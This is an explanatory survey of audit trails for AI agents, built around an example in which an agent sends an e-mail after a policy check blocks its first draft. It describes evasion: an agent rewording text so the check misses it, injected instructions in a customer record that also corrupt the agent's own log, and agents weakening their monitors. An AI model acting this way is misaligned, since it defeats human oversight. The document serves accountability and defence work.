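# Audit trails for autonomous AI systems: what is logged, who may read it, and who may change it

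## What an audit trail is and who handles it

An audit trail is a chronological record that shows an outsider what happened and on whose authority. Accountants use the term for the documents that support each entry in a ledger, and hospitals use it for the list of people who opened a patient's file. In computing, the trail usually consists of entries that software writes when people log in, open files or change settings.

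An audit trail can also record the actions of an AI agent, which is an AI system that works on a task over several steps by calling tools such as a database, an e-mail program or a command line. A tool call is one request to an outside program, together with its arguments and result. A company can ask an employee about an e-mail that went out yesterday. If it asks an agent, the answer is newly generated text that may not match what the agent did, so the company needs a record made at the time.

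### Six events and a complaint

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe a company's agent that reads customer records and sends an e-mail on an employee's behalf. Slightly adapted, their scenario has six events:

- E1: An employee asks the agent to send an e-mail that draws on customer records.
- E2: The agent queries the customer database.
- E3: The agent tries to send a first e-mail, and a policy check blocks it.
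- E4: The agent writes a second draft.
- E5: A human approves the second draft.
- E6: The agent sends the e-mail.

The next day the recipient complains that the e-mail disclosed too much.

If the company recorded only E2 and E6, an auditor would see a query followed by an e-mail, which looks routine. As Nian and colleagues point out, nobody could tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy. The second draft may have left out the offending data, or reworded it so that the check no longer caught it.

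### Event records, logs and traces

The smallest unit of an audit trail is the event record, an entry that describes one action, decision or change. *Audit Trails*, a chapter of an older security handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists what a record contains: when the event occurred, the user ID associated with it, the program or command that started it, and the result. The chapter's sample lines from a mail program show a sender, a recipient, a message size, a delay of a second or two and the status "Sent". A record like that for E6 would prove that an e-mail went out, but it would not help with the complaint because it doesn't include the e-mail's text.

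A log is a collection of such entries. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, a draft for NIST (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), defines it as a record of the events within an organisation's computing assets and lists uses ranging from tuning performance to investigating an attack. A collection of entries is still a log if some are missing or a reader cannot connect them.

Connecting them is the job of a trace. In OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, from an open-source project that supplies tools for collecting data from running software, a trace is the path of one request through several services. It consists of spans, each covering a single operation. A trace of the example would tie the query at E2 to the e-mail at E6 as parts of one job. (A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is something else: the text a model produces while working towards an answer or action.)

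A log or trace is an audit trail if a reader can later use it to work out what happened. NIST's online glossary gives several definitions of *audit trail*, one of which requires a record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of events from inception to results. This is better than another of its definitions, which describes the record itself as reconstructing and examining the activities, when that is the reader's job. The requirement is demanding because what counts as sufficient depends on the question someone later asks. The glossary's entry for *audit log*, a near-synonym, adds the idea of documentary evidence.

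In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) go further, defining an audit trail for language models as a chronological, tamper-evident record of lifecycle events and governance decisions. It links technical facts, such as the data version and the configuration, with the people who own the system, approve it or waive a rule for it. Tamper-evident means that later changes to the record can be detected, though not necessarily prevented. Under this definition, the approval at E5 belongs in the same record as the draft at E4, so an e-mail in the approver's inbox is not enough.

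The lifecycle Ojewale and colleagues describe is mostly that of the model, from training and evaluation to deployment and monitoring. Nian and colleagues object that such a record omits what an agent does while it runs, including tool calls, retries and handovers to other agents. The objection is largely fair, although the earlier scheme does have an event for a triggered guardrail, which would cover E3. Someone investigating the complaint needs both kinds of entry to find out what the agent did at E3 and E4 and which version of the model it was running on that day.

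### Debugging, monitoring and system cards

Companies that run software already collect a great deal of data about it, and a manager might reasonably ask why that isn't enough.

Most of this data serves observability, the practice of equipping software so that engineers can work out from the outside why it misbehaves. OpenTelemetry presents it as a way to troubleshoot problems, including ones that nobody foresaw. It advises that engineers do not need to keep every trace when the large majority of requests succeed without undue delay. If the company keeps one trace in a hundred, chosen at random, its engineers can still see that the agent has become slow. But there is a 99% chance that the company did not keep the trace for the particular e-mail that the recipient complained about.

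Audit logs usually have long retention periods, and the software provider must guarantee that they are complete, according to ApeiroRA's *Audit Logging*, the documentation of a European cloud-software project. The project also aims to bring audit logging to OpenTelemetry so that the two can share infrastructure. Even if every log entry is delivered, the audit trail will have gaps if the right things weren't chosen for recording. Nian and colleagues argue that a dashboard showing every prompt and tool name can still be inadequate for an auditor who needs the approvals and the caller's identity.

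Monitoring means watching a system in order to step in. The policy check at E3 is a small monitor that can block actions. NIST describes monitoring as one use of audit data, in which software examines entries as they appear or a person reviews a batch of them later. The handbook also warns that reviewing records by hand in real time is almost never feasible on large multi-user systems. In practice, monitoring relies heavily on automated rules, which catch only what the people who wrote them anticipated, and in the example no rule stopped E6.

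Nian and colleagues accept that blocking harmful actions matters a great deal, but they don't see it as a substitute for reconstructing them. People will want an explanation of any blocked action, a trace of any allowed one, and the origin of any human override. The six events cover all of these.

An audit trail records what a system did, unlike documentation, which describes the system itself. One example of documentation is a system card, in which a developer sets out a system's capabilities, evaluations and known limits. Ojewale and colleagues regard such documents as snapshots, often compiled by hand for a particular release. In their invented example, a bank's chatbot points a customer to an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank has to find out which version was live at the time, which prompt templates and settings were active, and who approved them. They write that in many current deployments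 this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and e-mail threads. A system card would not contain it, but the team should record in the audit trail which card it relied on when it chose the model.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that purpose. Auditing is the work of reconstructing behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. More auditing can't make up for missing evidence. If the trail lacks E5, an auditor can't determine from the trail alone whether the agent had the approval that the policy required.

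Their central claim is that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". This follows almost directly from their definitions, which a lawyer might not accept. A court could conceivably order the company to pay for the disclosure without learning which component failed, and many people would call that accountability. But the court could not apportion fault between the employee, the approver, the policy check and the agent without evidence, so this narrower kind of accountability is the one that depends on the record.

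*Auditable Agents* argues that audit trails will remain important even if models behave better, because many failures come from changing external services, tools, human approvals and combinations of agents. That seems right for the example, where the database may have returned more than the agent asked for, or the approver may have clicked without reading. Improving the model would not fix either problem or leave evidence of it.

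Ojewale and colleagues concede that a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes, and this is true of even a perfect trail. An auditor can see that E4 followed E3, but whether the agent reworded the e-mail to satisfy the policy or to evade it is a matter of interpretation.

### The parties and what they could gain

Several parties produce, keep or read the record, or appear in it, and most of them could benefit from a flaw in it.

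| Party | Part in the example | Possible gain from a false or missing entry |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded system: the agent and the software it runs in | Queries, drafts and sends | Without E3, the second draft passes for a first attempt, and the developer escapes questions about the retry |
| Capture point: the place in the software that observes an event and turns it into an event record | Could sit between the agent and the e-mail program | None of its own, but its builders save work and running costs by skipping events |
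| Custodian: the person, team or organisation that stores the trail and administers access to it | The company's security team, or an outside supplier | A gap may spare the company a penalty or a lawsuit |
| System administrator: the person who runs the machines | Maintains the database, the policy check and the storage | Can hide a mistake, such as loosening the policy check before E6 |
| Auditor: anyone, inside or outside the organisation, who reads the record in order to judge the system or its operator | Investigates the complaint | Can hide a fault that an earlier review missed, or browse personal data unnoticed |
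| People whose data appear in the record | Customers at E2, the employee at E1, the approver at E5 | Customers have one copy fewer of their data in circulation; the employee or approver can shift blame to the agent |

An agent can damage a record without having a motive, as long as it can write to the record and something leads it to do so. Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and found an add-on that instructed the agent to modify a memory file that influences its long-term behaviour. They do not report an attack, but they worry that a compromised add-on could use the same route to change how the agent behaves in later sessions without anyone detecting it. An audit file that the agent can write to would have the same weakness.

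Administrators can tamper with the record even more easily, because their job is to change things on the machines. NIST's sample system log shows a user setting the machine's date. Anyone who can do that can put the wrong time on later entries. In a chronological record, that may be enough to make an approval given after an e-mail was sent appear to have come before it, as it should have. Intruders who gain similar powers may modify entries to "cover their tracks", as the handbook puts it. The handbook also notes that staff who manage access permissions may have no need to see the audit logs. This is an early form of separation of duties, dividing powers so that no single person or process can both commit an act and hide it.

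Ojewale and colleagues note that audit trails shift the burden of accountability from external watchdogs to developers and deployers, which raises the question of who controls access to the logs. In the example, the company that sent the e-mail may also be the custodian of the evidence about it. Even an accurate record can be unwelcome to the employee and the approver, because their employer can use it to monitor them.

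### Hashes and digital signatures

Because so many parties have an interest in the record, an auditor needs to be able to check it without relying on anyone's word, and two cryptographic tools help with this.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file or a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma almost certainly gives a different one. With a sound method, nobody can in practice find two texts that share a hash. If the company hashes the text the approver saw at E5 and the text the agent sent at E6, an auditor can compare the hashes to check whether the texts match.

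A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a text using that key. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to check that the key's holder signed exactly that text.

Engineers can also link the hashes of successive entries into a hash chain, so that checking the sequence reveals a change to any entry. None of these methods ensures that an entry is accurate when it is recorded. If the capture point records the wrong recipient at E6, the methods will protect that incorrect entry.

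### What the investigator must find out

Nian and colleagues begin with three questions about the complaint: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They then derive five conditions that the evidence must meet before an auditor can defend the answers. For the e-mail, the questions become quite specific:

- Which customer records did the agent receive at E2, and did the employee's request call for them?
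- What did the first e-mail contain, and which rule blocked it at E3?
- What did the agent change at E4, and did the policy check examine the new version?
- Did the approver at E5 see the whole text, know about the earlier block and have the authority to approve?
- Is the e-mail that the recipient holds the same one that the approver saw?
- Who has been able to add, alter or delete entries since then, and could anyone else tell if they had?

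## What the record must contain

When an auditor has finished investigating the complaint about the e-mail, he or she has to reach a verdict. Nian and colleagues break that verdict into five parts: the action in question, the circumstances in which it took place, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the supporting record from alteration. Each part needs a different kind of evidence, which gives the five conditions:

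- Action recoverability: the auditor can work out from the record what the agent did.
- Lifecycle coverage: the record shows the whole run, including blocked attempts, retries and approvals.
- Policy checkability: the record contains the fields that someone needs in order to decide whether the agent followed a rule.
- Responsibility attribution: the auditor can trace an action back to the person who started it, through every agent and tool in between.
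- Evidence integrity: the auditor can tell whether anyone has altered the record.

Any of these can fail while the other four appear to hold. A log might contain every step and name everyone involved, and still be poor evidence because an administrator could have edited it. Nian and colleagues therefore treat integrity as the foundation for the rest, and grade it on a scale from no protection to digital signatures. Policy checks also depend on recoverable actions and lifecycle coverage, since nobody can check a rule against a step that isn't in the record.

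They considered adding timeliness or privacy as a sixth condition. But they already measure the delay between a violation and its discovery as part of policy checkability, and they class privacy as a limit on what a company may collect or keep. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof that five conditions are enough, and that agents acting in the physical world might need more. They also have not yet carried out a complete audit that measures all five on one deployed system.

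### Coverage and fidelity

The company does not have to record everything that happens inside the model. Nian and colleagues ask for the policy-relevant actions, such as tool calls, database queries, file operations, approvals and handovers to other agents. Whoever deploys the agent specifies which actions count. Two measures then describe how well the log captures them:

Coverage = relevant actions with at least one recoverable field ÷ all relevant actions

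Fidelity = the average, over the relevant actions in the record, of (required fields recovered ÷ required fields)

The required fields are the smallest set from which a reader could reconstruct the action's outward effect.

Suppose the company counts E2, E3, E5 and E6 as relevant and requires six fields for each: the time, the agent, the person the agent was acting for, the tool or check involved, the input, and the result. Its log has entries only for E2 and E6, and each entry contains only the time, the agent and the tool. Two of the four relevant events are logged, so coverage is 0.5. Each entry has three of the six required fields, so fidelity is also 0.5.

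Coverage and fidelity are both 0.5, but they need different fixes. Logging the blocked attempt and the approval in the same sparse format would raise coverage to 1 and leave fidelity at 0.5. Filling in the missing fields for E2 and E6 would raise fidelity to 1 and leave coverage at 0.5. Because fidelity ignores actions missing from the log, it can make an incomplete log look better than it is. This log holds six of the 24 fields required across all four actions, or a quarter.

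A company can also raise its coverage score by shortening the list of relevant actions. If it dropped approvals from the list, coverage would rise from one half to two thirds with no new entries. By convention, a run with no relevant actions scores 1 on both measures. An auditor should therefore ask for the list before looking at the scores.

Lifecycle coverage has its own measures, which count phases of the run. If each of the six events is a separate phase, the log covers two of the six, and its "gap burden", the amount of activity it misses, is four steps. Gap burden is useful because a log that misses one phase in ten may have missed one step or a thousand.

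Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if its scores meet thresholds that the company sets, but they offer no guidance on where to set them. This omission is serious because a log with 99% coverage would be useless for this complaint if the missing 1% consisted of blocked attempts.

### Undecidable rules

The company has a rule that the agent may not send an e-mail without prior approval. The log records a sent e-mail but no approval. This doesn't establish whether the agent broke the rule, because a human may have approved the e-mail without the software recording it. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record. Another rule, that the agent may query the customer database only during office hours, is decidable from the same log because the entry for E2 includes the time. If the company has only these two rules, half of its rules are decidable.

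Their proposition on missing fields generalises the example. It covers any rule that needs certain fields to be decided, provided at least one step of the run could supply them. If even one of those fields is missing from the record of every such step, the rule is undecidable.

To prove this, they pool the fields recorded for all of those steps. Deciding the rule requires every field on the list to be in the pool, so the rule can't be decided if a field is missing from every step's record. In the example, the steps are E5 and E6, and the missing field is the approval decision. E5 has no entry, and the entry for E6 gives only the time, the agent and the tool. Adding any number of entries in the same format would still leave out the approval decision.

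This is not a deep result, by the paper's own account, and the proof does little more than spell out what "required" means. The list should contain the fields needed to prove compliance, but fewer may be enough to prove a breach. For example, if the rule required a manager's approval before sending and the record showed that the only approver was a trainee, an auditor could find a violation without knowing the time of the approval.

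The company can still use the proposition before it deploys the agent, by listing the fields that each rule needs and comparing them with the log format. If it waits until after deployment, it cannot recover any field from past runs that left no trace anywhere. For the approval rule, the company could add an approval field to every entry for a sent e-mail and have the software write "none" when there was no approval, because a blank might only mean that the software failed to record one.

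Suppose the company does log E5, with the approver's name and a time earlier than E6. The rule is then decidable, and the agent complied with it. But the log doesn't show which text the human approved. The agent could have changed the draft after E5, and the auditor would see the same two entries. The company presumably wants the agent to send only the text that a human approved, and this stricter rule is still undecidable.

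The record also needs a hash of the approved text, to compare with a hash of the text sent at E6. Both hashes must cover the recipients and attachments as well as the body, or they would still match if the agent sent the approved words to the wrong person. They must also cover the same part of the message in the same format, because a footer that the mail program adds after approval would otherwise change the hash. The software should compute the hash of the approved text from what appeared on the approver's screen, not from a copy that the agent supplies.

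Even matching hashes would not settle the complaint, because someone has to read the e-mail to decide whether it disclosed too much. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to structural policies, which are rules that a program can check from recorded fields. They give a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer as an example of a rule outside it. The recipient has a copy of the e-mail, and the auditor could use the hash from E6 to confirm that the copy is genuine.

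### The fields in detail

Two published field lists illustrate what engineers currently propose to record. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) sets out a log format for AI agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Sharif submitted it as an individual in March 2026 and revised it in August, so it is one person's proposal and not a standard. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are a shared vocabulary for data about calls to models and tools. They are not settled either, because *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has the status "Development".

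The record must first identify both the agent and the people behind it. Sharif requires an agent identifier and a software version in every record. But he provides an identifier for a human operator only where someone intervenes in or overrides an action, and he prefers a pseudonym or a role to a real name. No mandatory field identifies the employee who made the request at E1. TinyFish's commentary *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* raises much the same objection to OpenTelemetry's conventions. Their fields for an agent's identifier, name and version show a developer which software ran, but they don't show an auditor who authorised it or under what constraints.

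It also matters whose identity the agent uses. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing agreement that an agent should act explicitly on a person's behalf under its own identity. If the agent logged in to the mail program with the employee's password, the entry for E6 would name the employee as the sender, and the auditor couldn't tell from it whether a person or an agent had sent the e-mail. Some systems create agents for a single task and then delete them, so the record has to preserve identities that no longer exist anywhere else.

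Sharif makes the model identifier optional. He recommends that the first record of a session include a hash of the configuration and a list of the tools available to the agent. A reader could tell from the hash that the configuration had changed between two runs, but not how, unless the company had kept the old versions. Ojewale and colleagues want the trail to cover prompt templates, output settings, guardrails and tool configuration, though not "every low-level knob". In the example, the version of the policy check matters at least as much as that of the model, since the second draft may have passed only because the check had changed.

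Instructions include the employee's request, the company's standing orders to the agent, and any text the agent read during the task. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists a field for the chat history supplied to the model, including tool calls and their results. Sharif stores only a hash of the input. The difference matters because a customer record retrieved at E2 could contain a sentence that the agent treats as an order, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. An auditor could find that sentence in the chat history but not in a hash.

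Tool arguments and results raise the same issue. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data returned. For E2, the arguments would show which customers the agent asked about, and the results would show whether the database returned more than that. Sharif bans raw inputs and outputs from the record and requires hashes of the parameters and the response. A company that needs the originals must keep them in a separate system with access controls, linked by the record's identifier. From the hashes alone, the auditor could confirm that a copy of the query was genuine but could not reconstruct the query.

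Refusals and retries need their own entries. Sharif's format has an outcome called "denied" and nine suggested reason codes, for cases such as a missing permission, a revoked agent or a party under sanctions. None covers an e-mail with too much personal data, so the company would have to define its own code for E3. Sharif also requires the software to record a denied decision before the action could have run, because a denial logged afterwards is no evidence that anything was stopped. The format has no record type for a retry. An auditor can infer one from the order of entries, but this gets difficult if the agent handles several e-mails in one session. Including the blocked attempt's identifier in the entry for the second draft would solve this.

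The draft is weak on approvals. Its record type for referring a decision to a human includes the reason and the person or system that received it, but the hash of what that person was shown is optional. A log can therefore follow the format and still have the gap described above. Sharif's sample trail, in which an agent transfers £500, has a similar gap. One record logs the authorisation and the next logs the payment, citing the first record's identifier, but only the payment record contains a hash of the payment's parameters. An auditor can see that the payment record cites an authorisation, but cannot check that the authorisation was for the same payee.

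When one agent delegates to another, a log can easily omit the person who started the task. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that hands work to a second agent, which then uses an add-on to call an outside service. If the log contains only the second agent's call, nobody can trace the task back to its origin. They measure attribution as the share of relevant actions for which the record gives the complete chain from whatever carried out the action back to whoever initiated it. The sparse log in the example scores zero because it records the agent but not the employee who started the task.

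Sharif's delegation record identifies the receiving agent and includes a hash of the task description. If an agent splits its work into parallel branches, each branch gets its own session, which the original session must reference. Aegis, a program that shares some authors with *Auditable Agents*, checks tool calls before they run. It records their full arguments and outputs but only the immediate caller and some session information. Bengio and colleagues assign the job of keeping trails coherent across several agents to whoever operates the software that coordinates them.

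| Matter | Sharif's draft | OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Mandatory identifier and version | Identifier, name and version |
| Person who authorised the run | No mandatory field | None, according to TinyFish |
| Model | Optional identifier | Model name, as part of the span's name |
| Tool arguments and results | Hashes only | Readable text |
| Connection between entries | Each record after the first carries the previous record's identifier and hash | Spans belong to a trace |
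| Status | Individual proposal, expires in February 2027 | Still in development |

Neither list is enough to investigate the complaint. OpenTelemetry's fields would show what the agent read and wrote, while Sharif's would better show what the policy check decided and whether anyone had since changed the record. A company could use both if it gave the entries a common identifier and also recorded the employee and a hash of the approved text.

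The record would also have to track changes in field names. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists additions to OpenTelemetry's conventions in every release from v1.37 to v1.41. Version 1.37 also replaced the field for the AI system with one for the provider. The software supplier Axiom's guide, *Manual instrumentation*, uses a slightly different name for the tool arguments field than the convention TinyFish quotes. An auditor who searched for one name would miss entries that used the other.

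Storage is rarely a good reason to leave out small fields such as an approver's identifier. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day, with hashes in place of text, would fill 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year. Full prompts and database results would take more space and create a second copy of the customers' data, which is why redaction matters.

### Decisions made outside the run

The agent's own actions may not explain why the second draft passed. For example, between E3 and E4 an administrator might have exempted the sales team from the policy check until the end of the month, and the agent's tool calls would not show that exemption.

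Ojewale and colleagues define three types of governance event for such decisions. An approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset, the release of a model version or a wider rollout. A risk waiver allows a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose, as in the sales team's exemption. An attestation is a formal statement, for instance that an evaluation was complete. Each event records who made the decision and why, the systems it applies to, any conditions, and supporting documents such as a risk assessment.

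The framework records these alongside technical events from every stage of a model's life. For a company that trains a model, the trail starts with the sources of the training data and the permissions to use them. For a company that buys a model, it starts with the model's name, version and licence, and the reasons for choosing it. Later events include configuration changes, incidents, and changes in who can modify the deployed system.

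The design has three layers:

- Capture: small pieces of code called emitters, attached to tools that engineers already use, produce an event when a training run starts or a deployment finishes. People enter the governance decisions themselves.
- Store: the software appends all events to one sequence and links each to the previous one with a hash.
- Use: auditors check the links, filter the events by model or deployment, compare two versions, and export what they need as evidence. The system can log those exports too.

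The records share a short list of fields, including an actor, an event type and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. With these fields, an investigator could pull out everything that happened to the e-mail agent's deployment that day and find the waiver between two configuration changes. Sharif's draft has no field for a deployment, so a company that wanted to join the two kinds of record would have to add one. Ojewale and colleagues also allow for stricter versions of their list. A regulated industry could, for example, require an approval event before any event that marks a completed deployment.

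Often no single company holds all the records. If the e-mail agent runs on another firm's model, that firm may refuse to share its logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the firm could instead publish a signed reference to an entry, along with a few harmless details such as the model version and a hash. The company running the agent could then check that the entry exists and fits its own record without seeing the rest.

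A small Python library, llm-audit-trail, is meant to show that the design is workable. A developer adds a few lines to a training script, and the library logs the settings and results of the run. Another component logs hashes of requests to a web service and of its responses, with an optional short preview of the text. A command-line program prompts managers for the owner, reason and scope of an approval, waiver or attestation. A verifier recomputes the hashes and reports the first mismatch.

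The paper describes the library as a proof of concept that covers only part of the design. The sample log comes from example components, and the paper leaves the question of how people in real organisations use such records to future field studies. The library can require a manager to enter a reason for a waiver, but it can't stop the manager from typing "business need" every time.

### The dispute over reasoning traces

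None of these fields would show the auditor why the agent rewrote the e-mail as it did, but the reasoning trace might. It could contain a plan to remove the customer's account number, or to write the number out in words so that the policy check would miss it.

The Singapore Consensus came out of a May 2026 meeting of AI researchers, companies and government bodies. Its companion report lists auditability as the third of ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. In the report, Bengio and colleagues ask developers to log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, together with reasoning traces that show how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Rejected plans are a good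 reason to keep these traces, because a plan that the agent drops before calling any tool may not be recorded anywhere else.

The main objection is that a trace may misreport what drove the action. Ojewale and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues on unfaithful explanations in this kind of reasoning, and newer models have shown the same fault. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which hints were added to questions and sometimes changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones, but they show that an auditor can't assume a trace mentions everything that influenced the action.

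Nian and colleagues, citing Zhao (2026), also point out that an ordinary trace of tool calls shows what each step did but not what it relied on. An auditor who sees the agent read a customer record and then write a draft has to infer that the record affected the draft. A reasoning trace gives only the model's own account of that connection.

Traces can also expose sensitive text. An agent that reasons about a customer's account may copy the details into its trace. Bengio and colleagues report that Google's approach to secure agents includes logging intermediate reasoning only where feasible and treating logs as targets for attack, since they may contain user inputs and sensitive tool parameters. Ojewale and colleagues generally prefer metadata to raw text. Sharif goes further and provides only an optional hash of the reasoning. The hash is mainly useful to a company that keeps its traces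 elsewhere, which can later use it to prove that it hasn't altered them.

Nian and colleagues' five conditions do not depend on reasoning traces. An auditor can tell from the approval and the two hashes whether the agent sent the approved text, whatever its trace contains. It seems sensible to follow them here and never rely on a trace to show that an agent complied with a rule. Traces are still worth keeping for investigations, under tighter access than the rest of the record. They are better evidence that an agent broke a rule than that it complied. If a trace contains a plan to disguise the account number and the agent then sends an e-mail with the number in words, that is strong evidence of evasion. Finding only thoughts about politeness and clarity does little to show the agent was innocent, since the model may have left out what mattered.

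### Reconstructing a run and replaying it

Reconstructing a run means using the record to establish what happened, while replaying it means running the agent again from the same starting point and watching what it does. The five conditions concern reconstruction, so a company can meet them without being able to replay a run.

Replaying takes more data. The company would need the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn, and the same settings and instructions. It would also need the full text of everything the agent read, because the text can't be recovered from a hash. Recorded results would have to replace the live tools, or the agent might query a database that has changed since or send the customer's details a second time. Even then the output could differ, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

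For these reasons, a replay is poor evidence of what the agent originally did. The second run might produce a harmless e-mail even if the first run sent a harmful one. Replays are better for investigating causes, which the order of events can't settle. Investigators could remove a suspicious sentence from the customer record, run the agent 50 times with the sentence and 50 times without it, and compare how often it tries to disguise the account number. A clear difference would suggest that the sentence influenced the agent, but they would still need the original record to show that the agent had read it.

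## Who writes the record

If the agent wrote the audit trail, its own account would be the only evidence in the complaint about its conduct. Having the agent write the trail would be the easiest option, because it already has the employee's request, the query results and both drafts. The company could tell it to add a line to a file after each step, and the result would be readable and include reasons.

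### The argument against a sole author

The case against relying on such an account has four premises:

1. An audit trail must be capable of showing that the agent did something wrong.
2. An agent that writes its own record can omit an action or describe it wrongly.
3. Whatever makes the agent act wrongly can also make it write a wrong entry.
4. An auditor who has only the agent's record often can't tell a wrong entry from a right one.

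If these hold, something outside the agent's control should write at least part of the record.

The first premise follows from the purpose of an audit trail. The second doesn't require intent to deceive, since a language model can make mistakes when it summarises its own work. It might, for example, shorten E3–E6 to "sent the e-mail after approval". TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, notes that agents have also interfered with oversight by weakening their own monitors.

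The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose a customer record retrieved at E2 contains planted instructions to put the account number in the e-mail and not to mention the block at E3. The same model reads the instructions and writes both the e-mail and the log, so a single attack can corrupt both. A network failure could stop the e-mail without affecting the agent's account of it, but the faults that auditors most want to find often affect the log too.

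The fourth premise also has exceptions. An account may contradict itself, or the agent may admit that it reworded the e-mail to get past the check, and an auditor would have good reason to believe the admission. An account also becomes useful once there is another record to compare it with, so TechRadar's advice that companies treat it as "just a claim, not evidence" is a little too strong. If the agent reports one attempt and the other record contains two, the auditor learns something about how reliably the agent reports its actions.

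Recording from outside captures what the agent did but not why. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a NIST workshop where more than 400 participants discussed how conventional monitoring of networks, machines and user accounts can miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour. One of their priorities was to collect data from the "reasoning layer".

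The company can do much of this without having the agent write the record. The software that runs the model receives any reasoning trace the provider releases, and it can store a copy before the agent takes its next step. An auditor would then know that the model produced those words at that moment, but not whether they explain the rewrite at E4. The objection therefore still partly holds, but it doesn't justify letting the agent choose what to log.

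The argument also applies to a company that runs the agent, the observing software and the log store. Moving the log out of the agent's reach protects it from a manipulated agent, but not from a manager who would prefer no entry for E3.

### NIST's call for logs that agents cannot alter

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper asked for public comments on how to ensure that agents "log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". Taken literally, this wording means that the agent writes the log. The paper also asked how to tie each action to a human's authorisation so that nobody could later deny it.

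The centre received more than 600 responses, and in October it published ten principles in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles call for a tamper-evident trail of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter. This is closer to the argument above, though the agent could still write entries that it cannot later alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. The principles will guide its demonstrations but are not binding. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to examine how logging should change for AI incidents, which could lead to an update of its log-management guide.

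### Five capture points

**The agent's own report** can cover anything the model generates, including plans and reasons. It misses whatever the agent leaves out and anything the agent can't observe, such as a mail server dropping a message an hour after the agent sent it. The agent can stop reporting, and anyone whose text it reads and obeys can make it stop.

The runtime is the software that runs the agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how it typically works. When a request arrives, the runtime combines it with the chat history, stored memories and descriptions of the available tools, and sends all of this to the model. If the model's output contains a tool call, the runtime executes the call, adds the result to a running list of messages and sends the list back to the model. It repeats this until the task is complete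 or the agent reaches a step limit. The list typically holds the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, intermediate reasoning and the visible output.

A copy of that list is probably the most detailed single record of a run, but it can omit what happens inside a tool. If the agent starts a script that sends ten e-mails, the list will contain only the command and whatever the script printed.

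The developer can switch this capture point off, and sometimes the agent can too. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of a computer and the runtime to the kernel, the core program that controls access to the machine. Unlike an ordinary user, who can't rewrite the kernel, some agents can modify their own code to extend themselves. The researchers tested four widely used agents, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. All four enforced file restrictions at the same privilege level at which they processed input, so an attacker who took over the input processing might also get past the restrictions on a log file. The study left out coding assistants, whose makers usually control the environment more tightly, so its results don't extend to every runtime.

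A gateway is a program between the agent and its tools that every call has to pass through. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, uses the tool call as its unit of analysis because the call turns a plan into an outside action. The model that chose the action, the person who requested the task, the software that holds the password and the service that receives the call may all be separate. A gateway can record all four in one log entry if the runtime passes on their identities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, another opinion piece, argues that a policy layer, rather than the model's reasoning, should make each authorisation decision and record it with the policy version and any human approval.

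Whoever administers a gateway can stop it from recording. The gateway also misses the agent's reasoning, drafts the agent never submits and anything that takes another route. For example, an agent with a command line and the mail server's password could send an e-mail without using the e-mail tool. The company should therefore keep the passwords in the gateway and block other connections. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, gives similar voluntary advice to organisations that train or test highly capable agents, including sending network traffic through a monitored gateway. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance also includes a warning that operators should expect agents to find and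 exploit misconfigurations frequently.

**The operating system and network** can record which programs started, which files changed and which addresses the machine contacted. These records can reveal the ten e-mails from the script, or a connection that bypassed the gateway, but they contain little about what the activity meant. If the connection is encrypted, a network log shows the mail server's address, the time and the amount of data, but not the text. A system administrator, or an agent with administrator rights on the machine, can turn this logging off. Logging is safer on network equipment that the agent cannot access.

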